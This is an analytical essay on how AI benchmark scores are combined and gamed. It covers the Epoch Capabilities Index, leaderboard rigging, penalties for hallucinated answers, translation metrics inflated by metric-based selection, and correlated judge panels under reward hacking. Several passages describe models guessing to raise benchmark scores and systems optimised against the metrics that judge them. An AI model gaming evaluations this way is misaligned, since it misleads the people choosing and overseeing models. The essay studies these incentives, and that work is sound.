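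If nearly all benchmarks ranked models in the same order, the method of combining them would matter much less. There is good evidence that benchmark scores have a lot in common. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two underlying factors were enough to predict most scores fairly well. One tracks general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The other ranges from coding and long-document tasks at one end to competition mathematics and web research at the other.

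Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a model's scores on five benchmarks to estimate its other scores, with a median error of 3.93 points. This figure somewhat understates the error, because they chose the five benchmarks using the same data and counted those five scores as having no error. In a more realistic test on 27 models, they used only data from earlier releases plus five scores from each new model, and the median error was 4.83 points.

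Errors of this size matter when two models have similar scores. In a separate test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them. The predictions put 92.1% of pairs in the right order when the true gap was at least five points, but only 83.8% when the test included closer pairs. The researchers also warn that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails.

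Other researchers disagree about how much of the variation in scores the general factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks to a single factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the figure at about half for a different collection. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses a measure that would equal 1 if all benchmarks moved together, and reports values between 2.86 and 4.80 for leading models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the main factor's share fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but the first figure is based on only eight models and the second on only four.

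Including both old and new models probably exaggerates how much benchmarks agree. As Krakauer puts it, "early models are bad at everything; late models are good at everything", so two benchmarks can correlate strongly just because both rank new models above old ones. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks might disagree more about models released close together. People choosing a model usually compare recent ones, so a general factor may help them less than these figures suggest.

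### What a composite index does with the common factor

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this shared variation to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty d and slope s for each benchmark, so that the expected score is close to

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the benchmark has a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

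Developers rarely test new models on the benchmarks they used three years ago, and an old benchmark on which every model scores 95% can't distinguish them anyway. The ECI can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, provided other models' results connect the two sets of benchmarks. It also doesn't treat ten points on an easy test as equivalent to ten points on a hard one.

The index still involves choices. It gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more information about the common factor, so a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it excels at its speciality. A model's ECI can also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds other models or benchmarks, a mild version of the problem with Llama-2. Developers can raise a model's ECI by optimising it for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone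 can download, do this more aggressively.

The index may not measure a single underlying ability. Epoch AI's article on "Claudiness" describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on many unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it make their models better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every skill. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But on a task no developer had prepared for, a high index would be much stronger evidence of good performance in the deep world than in the contingent one.

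The article gets its title from the second-largest factor in the data, which was only borderline significant. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on this factor, and high scores went with stronger performance on computer-use tasks and weaker performance on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards the factor as weak evidence for the contingent world, since it seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to work on.

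For a user, the second factor can matter more than the first. Suppose two models have the same ECI, but one is better at mathematics and the other at office software. An accounting firm and a mathematics department should probably choose differently, and neither would be misreading the data. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help with such choices. But an overall index doesn't show how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, and it can't be used to choose between groups of users whose aims conflict.

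### The value judgement in each method

Averaging scores treats a point on one metric as worth the same as a point on any other. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) reports that this assumes the metrics are homogeneous. The assumption is sensible for someone who will use a model on a mixture of tasks like the benchmark's and values every correct answer equally, but it makes little sense when the average combines accuracy with speed.

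The Borda count and the mean win rate treat each place in the ranking as equally valuable, however small the gap in scores. A model that beats ten nearly identical models by a tenth of a point gains ten places. Majority voting gives each metric one vote, so adding a second version of accuracy gives accuracy a second vote. Gordienko and colleagues note that evaluators can also deliberately count a metric several times if it matters more.

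*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that HELM's developers first ranked models by mean win rate because their tasks used metrics on different scales. For HELM Capabilities in 2025, they switched to the mean score because win rates depended on which models were in the comparison and were too sensitive to small differences in scores.

The same paper gives a reason to hesitate about that switch. It calculates how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to take it to the top of a leaderboard. The figures are medians over all the models:

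| Method | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A developer can raise a model's score on a task from 30% to 100% by training it on that task, and a few such gains can outweigh the results on all the other tasks in the mean score. Under mean win rate, the developer has to overtake other models on most of the tasks. The calculation assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score and doesn't affect other tasks, so it makes cheating look easier than it is.

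The typical model in this table is also far from the top, so a developer with a strong model would need to cheat less. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach first place with five tasks or fewer under the mean score, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under majority voting. Since adding weak models can reorder strong ones under mean win rate, a developer might also be able to manipulate that ranking by entering several weak models of its own.

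Evaluators can also report fewer metrics and leave readers to weigh them. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes two definitions of when a small subset of metrics represents the full set. Positional representation ensures that the subset keeps enough of each model's good results. For example, if the evaluator chooses a group size of 10, a model that comes first on 23 of 100 metrics must come first on at least two in the subset. It could still come first on every metric in the subset, which would exaggerate how good it is. Positional proportionality prevents this by keeping each model's share of good results similar in the subset and the full set. With an allowed error of 4 percentage points, a model that comes first on 20% of the full set must come first on between 16% and 24% of the subset.

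Procaccia and colleagues prove that the number of metrics needed for proportionality grows only with the logarithm of the number of models and with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes about four times as many metrics. The bound does not depend on the original number of metrics. A proportional subset also gives approximately the same Borda scores as the full set, so the ranking does not change much.

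Both definitions measure a subset against the full set of metrics. If 60 of the 100 metrics test mathematics and one tests honesty, a faithful subset will probably consist mostly of mathematics metrics and may leave out honesty. Procaccia and colleagues also provide a version in which evaluators name groups of metrics that the subset must represent. An evaluator who thinks honesty matters can use this version to keep honesty in the subset, but must choose to do so before running the algorithm.

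## Scoring wrong answers and unanswered questions

When a language model lacks the information to answer a question, it can guess or respond "I don't know." Evaluators have to decide how to score both types of response, and their decision can change which model ranks higher.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 68 right and 32 wrong. Model B gets 60 right and leaves 40 blank. A has the higher accuracy, 68% to 60%. But if a right answer adds 1 point, a blank adds 0, and a wrong answer subtracts L points, A scores 68 − 32L and B scores 60. B scores higher when L is more than 0.25.

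If both models know the same 60 answers, A got its other 8 correct answers by guessing on the 40 questions that B left blank. Someone writing a quiz who will check every answer anyway may be glad of the 8 extra correct answers, but someone who will act on the answers without checking them would probably prefer to avoid the 32 wrong ones.

### The AA-Omniscience test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that counts wrong answers and unanswered questions separately. It was developed at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, each with a short, definite answer. Models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident.

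Another model then sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). A partially correct answer is right but not precise enough, such as 25 when the answer is 24.8. The benchmark has three main metrics:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it left unanswered. The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Model A would have a hallucination rate of 100% and an index of 36, while Model B would have a rate of 0% and an index of 60.

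The three metrics contain only two independent pieces of information. The index always equals the accuracy minus the share of all questions answered wrongly, and that share is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share not answered correctly. Anyone who has two of the figures can therefore work out the third, and can also calculate what a model would score with a different penalty. For three models from the first set of results, the scores per 100 questions are roughly:

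| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 5 | −6 | −50 |
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 scores highest of these models only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a sixth of the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 1, it falls behind Haiku, which answered fewer than half as many questions correctly. With a penalty of 3, a model that never answers would score highest. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would already have come fourth of 36 on the index.

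### Results from 2026

In the spring of 2026, a different model led on each Artificial Analysis metric. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but an index of only 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest index, at 33, with an accuracy of 55%. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. In a later ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by rarely answering, so a low rate alone doesn't show that the model is useful.

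Artificial Analysis published hallucination rates for newer models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
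| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The leaderboard for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, with a rate of 4%. The extra reasoning at high effort may therefore have made the model guess more often.

Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, leads that leaderboard on both accuracy (79%) and the index (67). These figures imply that, out of 100 questions, it would answer 79 correctly, 12 incorrectly, and the other 9 partially or not at all. Its hallucination rate is then 12 out of 21, or 57%, nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

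Whether Fable 5.2 is better than Gemini 4 Argon depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 takes the first three places on the index at different effort settings, and the third of these scores is 64, so Argon can't have scored more than 64. Given Argon's hallucination rate of 4%, that limit means it got at most about 65% of the questions right. If it got 65%, it would overtake Fable 5.2 once a wrong answer subtracted more than about 1.3 times what a right answer adds. If it got only 50%, the penalty would have to be about 2.9 times what a right answer adds.

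The hallucination rate is also easy to misread. Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers are 12% of all questions and 57% of those it didn't get right, and a headline could use either figure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis's 59% for the closely related GPT-6.2 Astra is so much higher that the two companies probably use the same name for different measures.

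A deeper problem with using the rate to compare models is that the weight of an error depends on which model makes it. This makes the rate incoherent in the same sense that Hand said AUC was. One more wrong answer in place of a blank would add about 5 points to Fable 5.2's rate but less than 2 points to that of GPT-5, which had far more wrong or blank answers. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one of the 9 questions it had left blank or only partly answered, it would make no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20).

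This affects the company's overall ranking too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of its composite index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Learning the extra answer would add 0.10 points to Fable 5.2's overall score through accuracy and subtract 0.14 through hallucination, so the score would fall slightly. The Omniscience Index doesn't have this fault, and Fable 5.2's score on it would rise from 67 to 68.

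### Why another hallucination test may change little

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that adding tests like this one won't do much to stop models from guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement, and their explanation of why models hallucinate has two parts.

The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have seen the date, preferably several times. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in these cases. OpenAI's *Why language models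 hallucinate* therefore rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

The second part of Kalai and colleagues' paper explains why later training doesn't remove hallucinations. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", though perhaps less than for an answer containing a hallucination.

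If an honest model were copied and the copy always guessed when unsure, the copy would do better on the nine benchmarks. The honest model would do better on an added hallucination test, but a developer who wants to be near the top of most leaderboards would still release the copy.

Kalai and colleagues contrast guessing with a fault that developers can fix by adding one metric. If a model begins too many replies with "Certainly", its developers can measure that and train it to stop, because the change has almost no effect on its other scores. But guessing less often lowers a model's accuracy on nearly every other test.

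This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't fully explain how models behave. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all face the same popular benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates in late 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%, so a developer can evidently choose to address guessing.

There is also some evidence that a prominent hallucination test can help. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added one such test, AA-Omniscience, to its composite index in version 4.0. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 55% compared with 56%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement. But Google may have been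 working on reducing hallucinations before the index changed, and one model is limited evidence.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the popular benchmarks themselves, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. Each question would specify how confident the model should be before answering, and the scoring would be based on that threshold.

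To find the matching penalty, suppose a model has a probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L. Its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, and its score from leaving the question blank is 0. It should answer if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Calling this threshold t and solving for L gives

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% therefore needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold.) Net benefit uses the same odds to weigh false alarms. In the opening example, the penalty of 0.25 corresponds to a threshold of 20%, which is the share of A's extra guesses that were right.

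Stating the threshold matters because the best level of caution depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1, a model that answers whenever its confidence is at least 50% will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that waits for 90%. The more cautious model will score higher if the penalty is 9. When the question includes the threshold, a single model can adjust its caution and do best under either penalty.

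Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether this kind of scoring would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, and a simple method for catching guesses. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent, and declines to answer if they aren't. The table shows the average score without this check and then with it:

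| | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

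The check lowers every model's score on ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy has a reason not to use it. With a penalty of 1, the check raises every model's score, even when nobody tells the model about the penalty. The penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive in this experiment. The gains in the third column are less informative because Kalai and colleagues used a different check there, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

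Stating the scoring also helped separate what models knew from how willing they were to guess, most clearly for Claude Opus 4.5. Without instructions, its accuracy was 12 points below that of GPT-5 and Grok 4. Its scores imply that it left about a third of the questions unanswered, compared with 7% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4. When all three were instructed to make their best guess, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences in willingness to guess, and changing the instructions would have largely settled a dispute about which model knew more facts. Similarly, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini under the usual scoring because it answered almost everything, but GPT-5-mini was more accurate once the questions included the scoring rules.

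The models followed the higher thresholds poorly. They declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. Training on such questions might fix this. The experiment supports the claim about incentives, but because it involved no training, it doesn't show that models developed under the new scoring would hallucinate less.

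The main objection to the proposal is that real users rarely say how confident a model should be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing in ordinary conversations. Its scores would then be excellent, but most of its users would see no improvement. Evaluators could check for this by also including questions that don't state a penalty, but they would then have to decide themselves how bad a wrong answer was.

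Sorting responses into right, wrong and unanswered is also crude. "Probably 1912, but check" is more useful than no answer or a confident error, and a date that is wrong by a year is usually a less serious mistake than one that is wrong by a century. Kalai and colleagues give the example that overstating a lift's capacity is far more dangerous than making a small mistake when helping a student revise.

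### Who should set the penalty

Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect its likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They think stated thresholds would make grading objective even if chosen at random. They seem right about fairness to the models, since each would be given the rules. But a person choosing a model needs scores calculated with a penalty that fits their own situation.

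OpenAI's published guidance for its models doesn't say how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Kalai and colleagues note that it only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This implies a penalty greater than zero, so either model in the opening example could still be the right choice. The Omniscience Index uses a penalty of 1, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold would be too high for the quiz writer and much too low for a nurse who wants to know the maximum dose of a drug. If the nurse needed 95% confidence, the right penalty would be 19.

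Evaluators could report scores at several penalties for wrong answers instead of choosing one penalty for everyone, much as a decision curve shows net benefit across a range of thresholds. Hospitals could then agree on any model that scored highest at every penalty they considered plausible.

Developers would still have to set a default for people who don't state a threshold, and any default will suit some of them badly. A company that uses a model to answer customers' questions will also probably want a lower penalty for wrong answers than its customers would. The company pays its staff to handle each question the model declines, while a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund may lose the money.

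## Machine translation metrics that share the same errors

People tend to trust a result more when several metrics agree on it, which makes sense if the metrics make different mistakes. Machine translation is a good field for testing whether they do, because researchers have built dozens of automatic metrics for it and the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares them with human ratings.

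Many of these metrics measure overlap with a reference, usually a human translation of the same text. BLEU counts how many words and short phrases in a translation also appear in the reference, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. chrF does much the same with short strings of characters. If the reference is "The meeting starts at noon", the wrong translation "The meeting starts at nine" shares four of its five words with the reference, while the correct translation "The meeting begins at midday" shares only three.

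Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and they can treat "midday" and "noon" as equivalent. COMET uses the source text, the translation and a reference translation. BLEURT omits the source, and CometKiwi omits the reference. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard 2022 versions of COMET and CometKiwi learned from the same ratings, which is one reason to expect them to share errors.

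### Selecting translations with a metric

Developers also use metrics to improve translations. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a model produces a pool of candidate translations, and a metric scores each candidate using each of the others as a reference. The system outputs the candidate with the highest average score. The idea is that a translation resembling many others is less likely to contain a mistake than an unusual one.

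Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for cases where developers evaluate a system with the metric they used to build it, or with a related one. They had the translation model Tower-v2-7B produce 20 candidates for each passage in WMT's 2023 test set, then selected among them with each of four metrics. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model simply outputs the most probable next word at each step. These are the scores for English to Chinese:

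| Selection method | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 |

Selecting translations by COMET score raised COMET by 1.16 points. A gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but chrF and BLEU both fell by more than 3 points. Six of the nine metrics that Pombal and colleagues calculated improved, so a majority count would still have favoured the new system, but all six were learned metrics.

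They then compared how COMET and chrF changed on individual passages. When they replaced the model with one ten times larger, an improvement that didn't depend on any metric, the two scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of passages. When they selected with COMET, the scores moved together for about 63%, and for roughly a third of passages COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. COMET was inflated in the same way relative to human ratings in WMT's 2024 data.

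Selecting translations with one metric and evaluating them with another is a common precaution, but the result can still be flattering if the two metrics are correlated. BLEURT and COMET have a correlation of 0.75 across passages, and selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though less than it inflated BLEURT. Language models used as judges have the same problem. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, one such judge, raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78.

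Interference was milder when a metric influenced only the training data. Pombal and colleagues selected 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by their CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX scores, and trained a small model on each selection. Filtering beat random selection on most metrics. But each filtered model scored best on the metric used to select its data, so the scores could not show which filter to use.

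### When overlap metrics are the better guide

A fall in BLEU or chrF does not prove that translations got worse. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), Tan, Mitani and colleagues generated up to 1,024 candidates per passage and selected the one with the highest CometKiwi score. Two overlap metrics, BLEU and a variant of chrF, peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, while the learned metrics kept rising. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators confirmed that quality had improved. Their average rating of the smallest model's translations rose from 46 out of 100 with one candidate to 62 with 1,024.

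For Icelandic, the learned metrics again rose steadily with the number of candidates, while the overlap metrics fell for every model except the largest. The lower overlap scores reflected a real problem. When Tan and colleagues read the translations, they found that many mixed in words from irrelevant languages such as Chinese. CometKiwi had selected these translations, and the other learned metrics also scored them highly.

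A developer who sees learned metrics rise and overlap metrics fall can't tell from the scores which kind is wrong. Somebody who knows the language has to read the translations.

### Correcting an inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It takes translations from a system that did not use COMET and learns to predict their COMET scores from their scores on several other metrics. It then predicts COMET scores for the system that did use COMET and replaces the inflated scores with these predictions. If COMET gives a translation 90 but translations with similar scores on the other metrics usually get 86, the corrected score will be about 86.

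MintAdjust was tested on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024, where a system that used COMET to select its translations had come first in every automatic ranking but not in the human ones. The main measure gives a metric credit for ordering two systems as humans do, with similar statistical confidence. MintAdjust scored 0.8278 on this measure, and uncorrected COMET scored 0.8277. In comparisons with the strongest rival systems, they scored 0.685 and 0.678.

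These gains are very small. A version that used only metrics with access to a reference did better, at up to 0.866, but Pombal and colleagues found it by comparing variants on the same test data. Also, if every metric the method learns from overrates the same kind of translation, the predicted score will be too high as well.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

WMT's 2025 competition was a larger test of whether combining metrics helps. The organisers averaged five metrics into a score called AutoRank: two language-model judges, two learned metrics that use reference translations, and one learned metric that doesn't. They chose this mixture because different kinds of metric tend to fail in different ways. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless warned that the results might favour systems that use metrics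 to select their output.

Human annotators then rated about 20 entries for each of 16 language pairs. AutoRank had put one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in 15 of them. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that humans rated it considerably lower. Its possible human ranks, allowing for statistical uncertainty, included first place in only two of those 15 pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. Some of its results, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

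| From English to | Human rating | Best machine's human rating | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training explains the gap. Its developers had trained it to score well on a larger version of xCOMET, one of the five metrics in AutoRank, and on a language-model judge that used the same method as two of the others. This is plausible, and other systems that used metrics in training or selection also fell in the human ranking. The training may still have been useful, since Shy-hunyuan-MT has only 7 billion parameters and was the best of the small, open systems in 10 language pairs.

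AutoRank, an average of five metrics, failed badly on Egyptian Arabic. The four systems with the best AutoRank each got a human rating below 4 out of 100, while GPT-4.1, well behind them on AutoRank, got 77. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. A metric that doesn't take the target language into account will probably miss this. The two language-model judges were told which language to expect, but the average was still wrong.

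For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only a variant of the overlap metric chrF, because nobody had established whether the learned metrics worked for these languages. Bhojpuri was the only language pair in which Shy-hunyuan-MT did not rank first in the automatic evaluation, and human evaluators ranked it last. For Maasai, the chrF variant ranked it first, but human evaluators preferred five other entries and rated every translation below 10.

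The human ratings could correct the order of the systems that people rated, but AutoRank had also determined which systems they rated. In most language pairs, annotators never saw around 20 of the entries, so the human ratings could not show whether the metrics had badly underrated any of them.

Human ratings also have problems. The correlation between annotators who rated the same translations was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese. Some annotators of Serbian marked every word as an error because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and gave scores anywhere from 10 to 90. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that different human rating procedures also rank systems inconsistently. Such problems could not explain a result as large as the Egyptian Arabic one, but they could easily reverse the order of two systems a point apart.

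Later work has made the older learned metrics look even weaker. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested several methods of ranking eight translations of each text from the 2025 competition against the human ratings. The best learned metric had a rank correlation of 5% for Chinese and 9% for Russian, which is close to guessing. Language models that compared two translations at a time did better, at up to 23% and 31%. Lavie and colleagues had found that language-model judges were best at ranking whole systems, but chrF and two other simple metrics did better on individual passages.

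Wu and colleagues then used one of these judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to select their entry for the 2026 competition from translations by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash itself. Language-model judges tend to favour text from their own model family, so this choice could introduce an error that the earlier metrics did not have.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out mathematically how much a panel of judges gains from each new member. A judge here can be any metric or model that scores outputs. Suppose there are J judges, each judge's score is the true quality plus an error, all the errors have variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

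σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J

If the judges' errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/J. The panel is therefore worth the following number of independent judges:

effective number = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. The limit is 1/ρ, so adding more judges can never raise the count above 2. If the correlation were 0.1, ten judges would count as 5.3. How different the ten judges are therefore matters more than adding an eleventh.

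Afrin and Shihab measured real panels of four reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, and found an effective number of about 1.5. By the formula, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. They could not observe true quality, so they measured errors relative to a model outside the panel. Random errors in that model would make the panel look less independent than it was, while errors it shared with the panel would make the panel look more independent.

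The effective number also does not show how often all the judges fail on the same case. To work that out, a developer needs more than the correlations between pairs of judges.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

It is tempting to treat disagreement between judges as a warning sign and agreement as reassurance. To see why this fails, split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is specific to that judge, with the parts independent of each other. Averaging reduces only the second part:

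variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement is the average squared gap between each judge's score and the panel's mean. Since c moves every score by the same amount, it cancels out:

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Suppose two panels each have ten judges, and each judge's individual error, u, has variance 0.5. The judges on one panel also share an error with variance 0.5. Expected disagreement is 0.45 on both panels, but the variance of the average error is 0.05 without the shared error and 0.55 with it.

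More sophisticated statistics can't detect an error that all the metrics share from the scores alone. Suppose three metrics give a translation 88, 90 and 92. Its true quality may be 90, or it may be 60 with all three scores about 30 points too high. No calculation based on the scores can tell these cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that one can move any amount from the shared error to the true quality without changing any score. They conclude that finding a shared error requires either an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer, or extra assumptions about the errors.

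WMT's paragraph-level metrics share errors even though they can disagree widely. For about 24% of paragraphs, the highest and lowest ranks they gave the same system were at least 60% of the ranking apart. Their average still put the wrong systems on top in Egyptian Arabic, so this much disagreement does not show that the metrics are independent enough for their errors to cancel.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives a newer example. Machine translations that people had corrected had an average rank of 1.3 under FACET, an automatic metric, while translations that people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The corrected translations may be more polished, or FACET may be biased towards text that began as machine output. The paper offers both explanations and says that only human judgements can show which is right.

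Checking a set of metrics against an outside standard helps only if the standard's errors differ from theirs. According to WMT (2026), any reference translations in its 2026 metrics task will be machine output that people have corrected or that people or software have selected. A metric that compares translations with such a reference could favour systems that resemble the one that produced it.

Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors are better than one if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, because the anchors' noise then drops out of the calculation. Such anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two models from different families, whose scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The disagreement on open-ended prompts is the bigger problem, because a program can check the answers to mathematics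 problems without anchors.

### Searching through more candidates

A small shared error can matter more when a system searches through many candidates, because the highest-scoring candidate is often one that the judges overrate. Suppose the panel's average error has variance v and large errors are no more common than on a bell curve. The probability that a given candidate's error exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2v). With K candidates, the probability that at least one error exceeds t is at most K·e^(−t²/2v), and this bound is small only when t is above roughly √(2v ln K).

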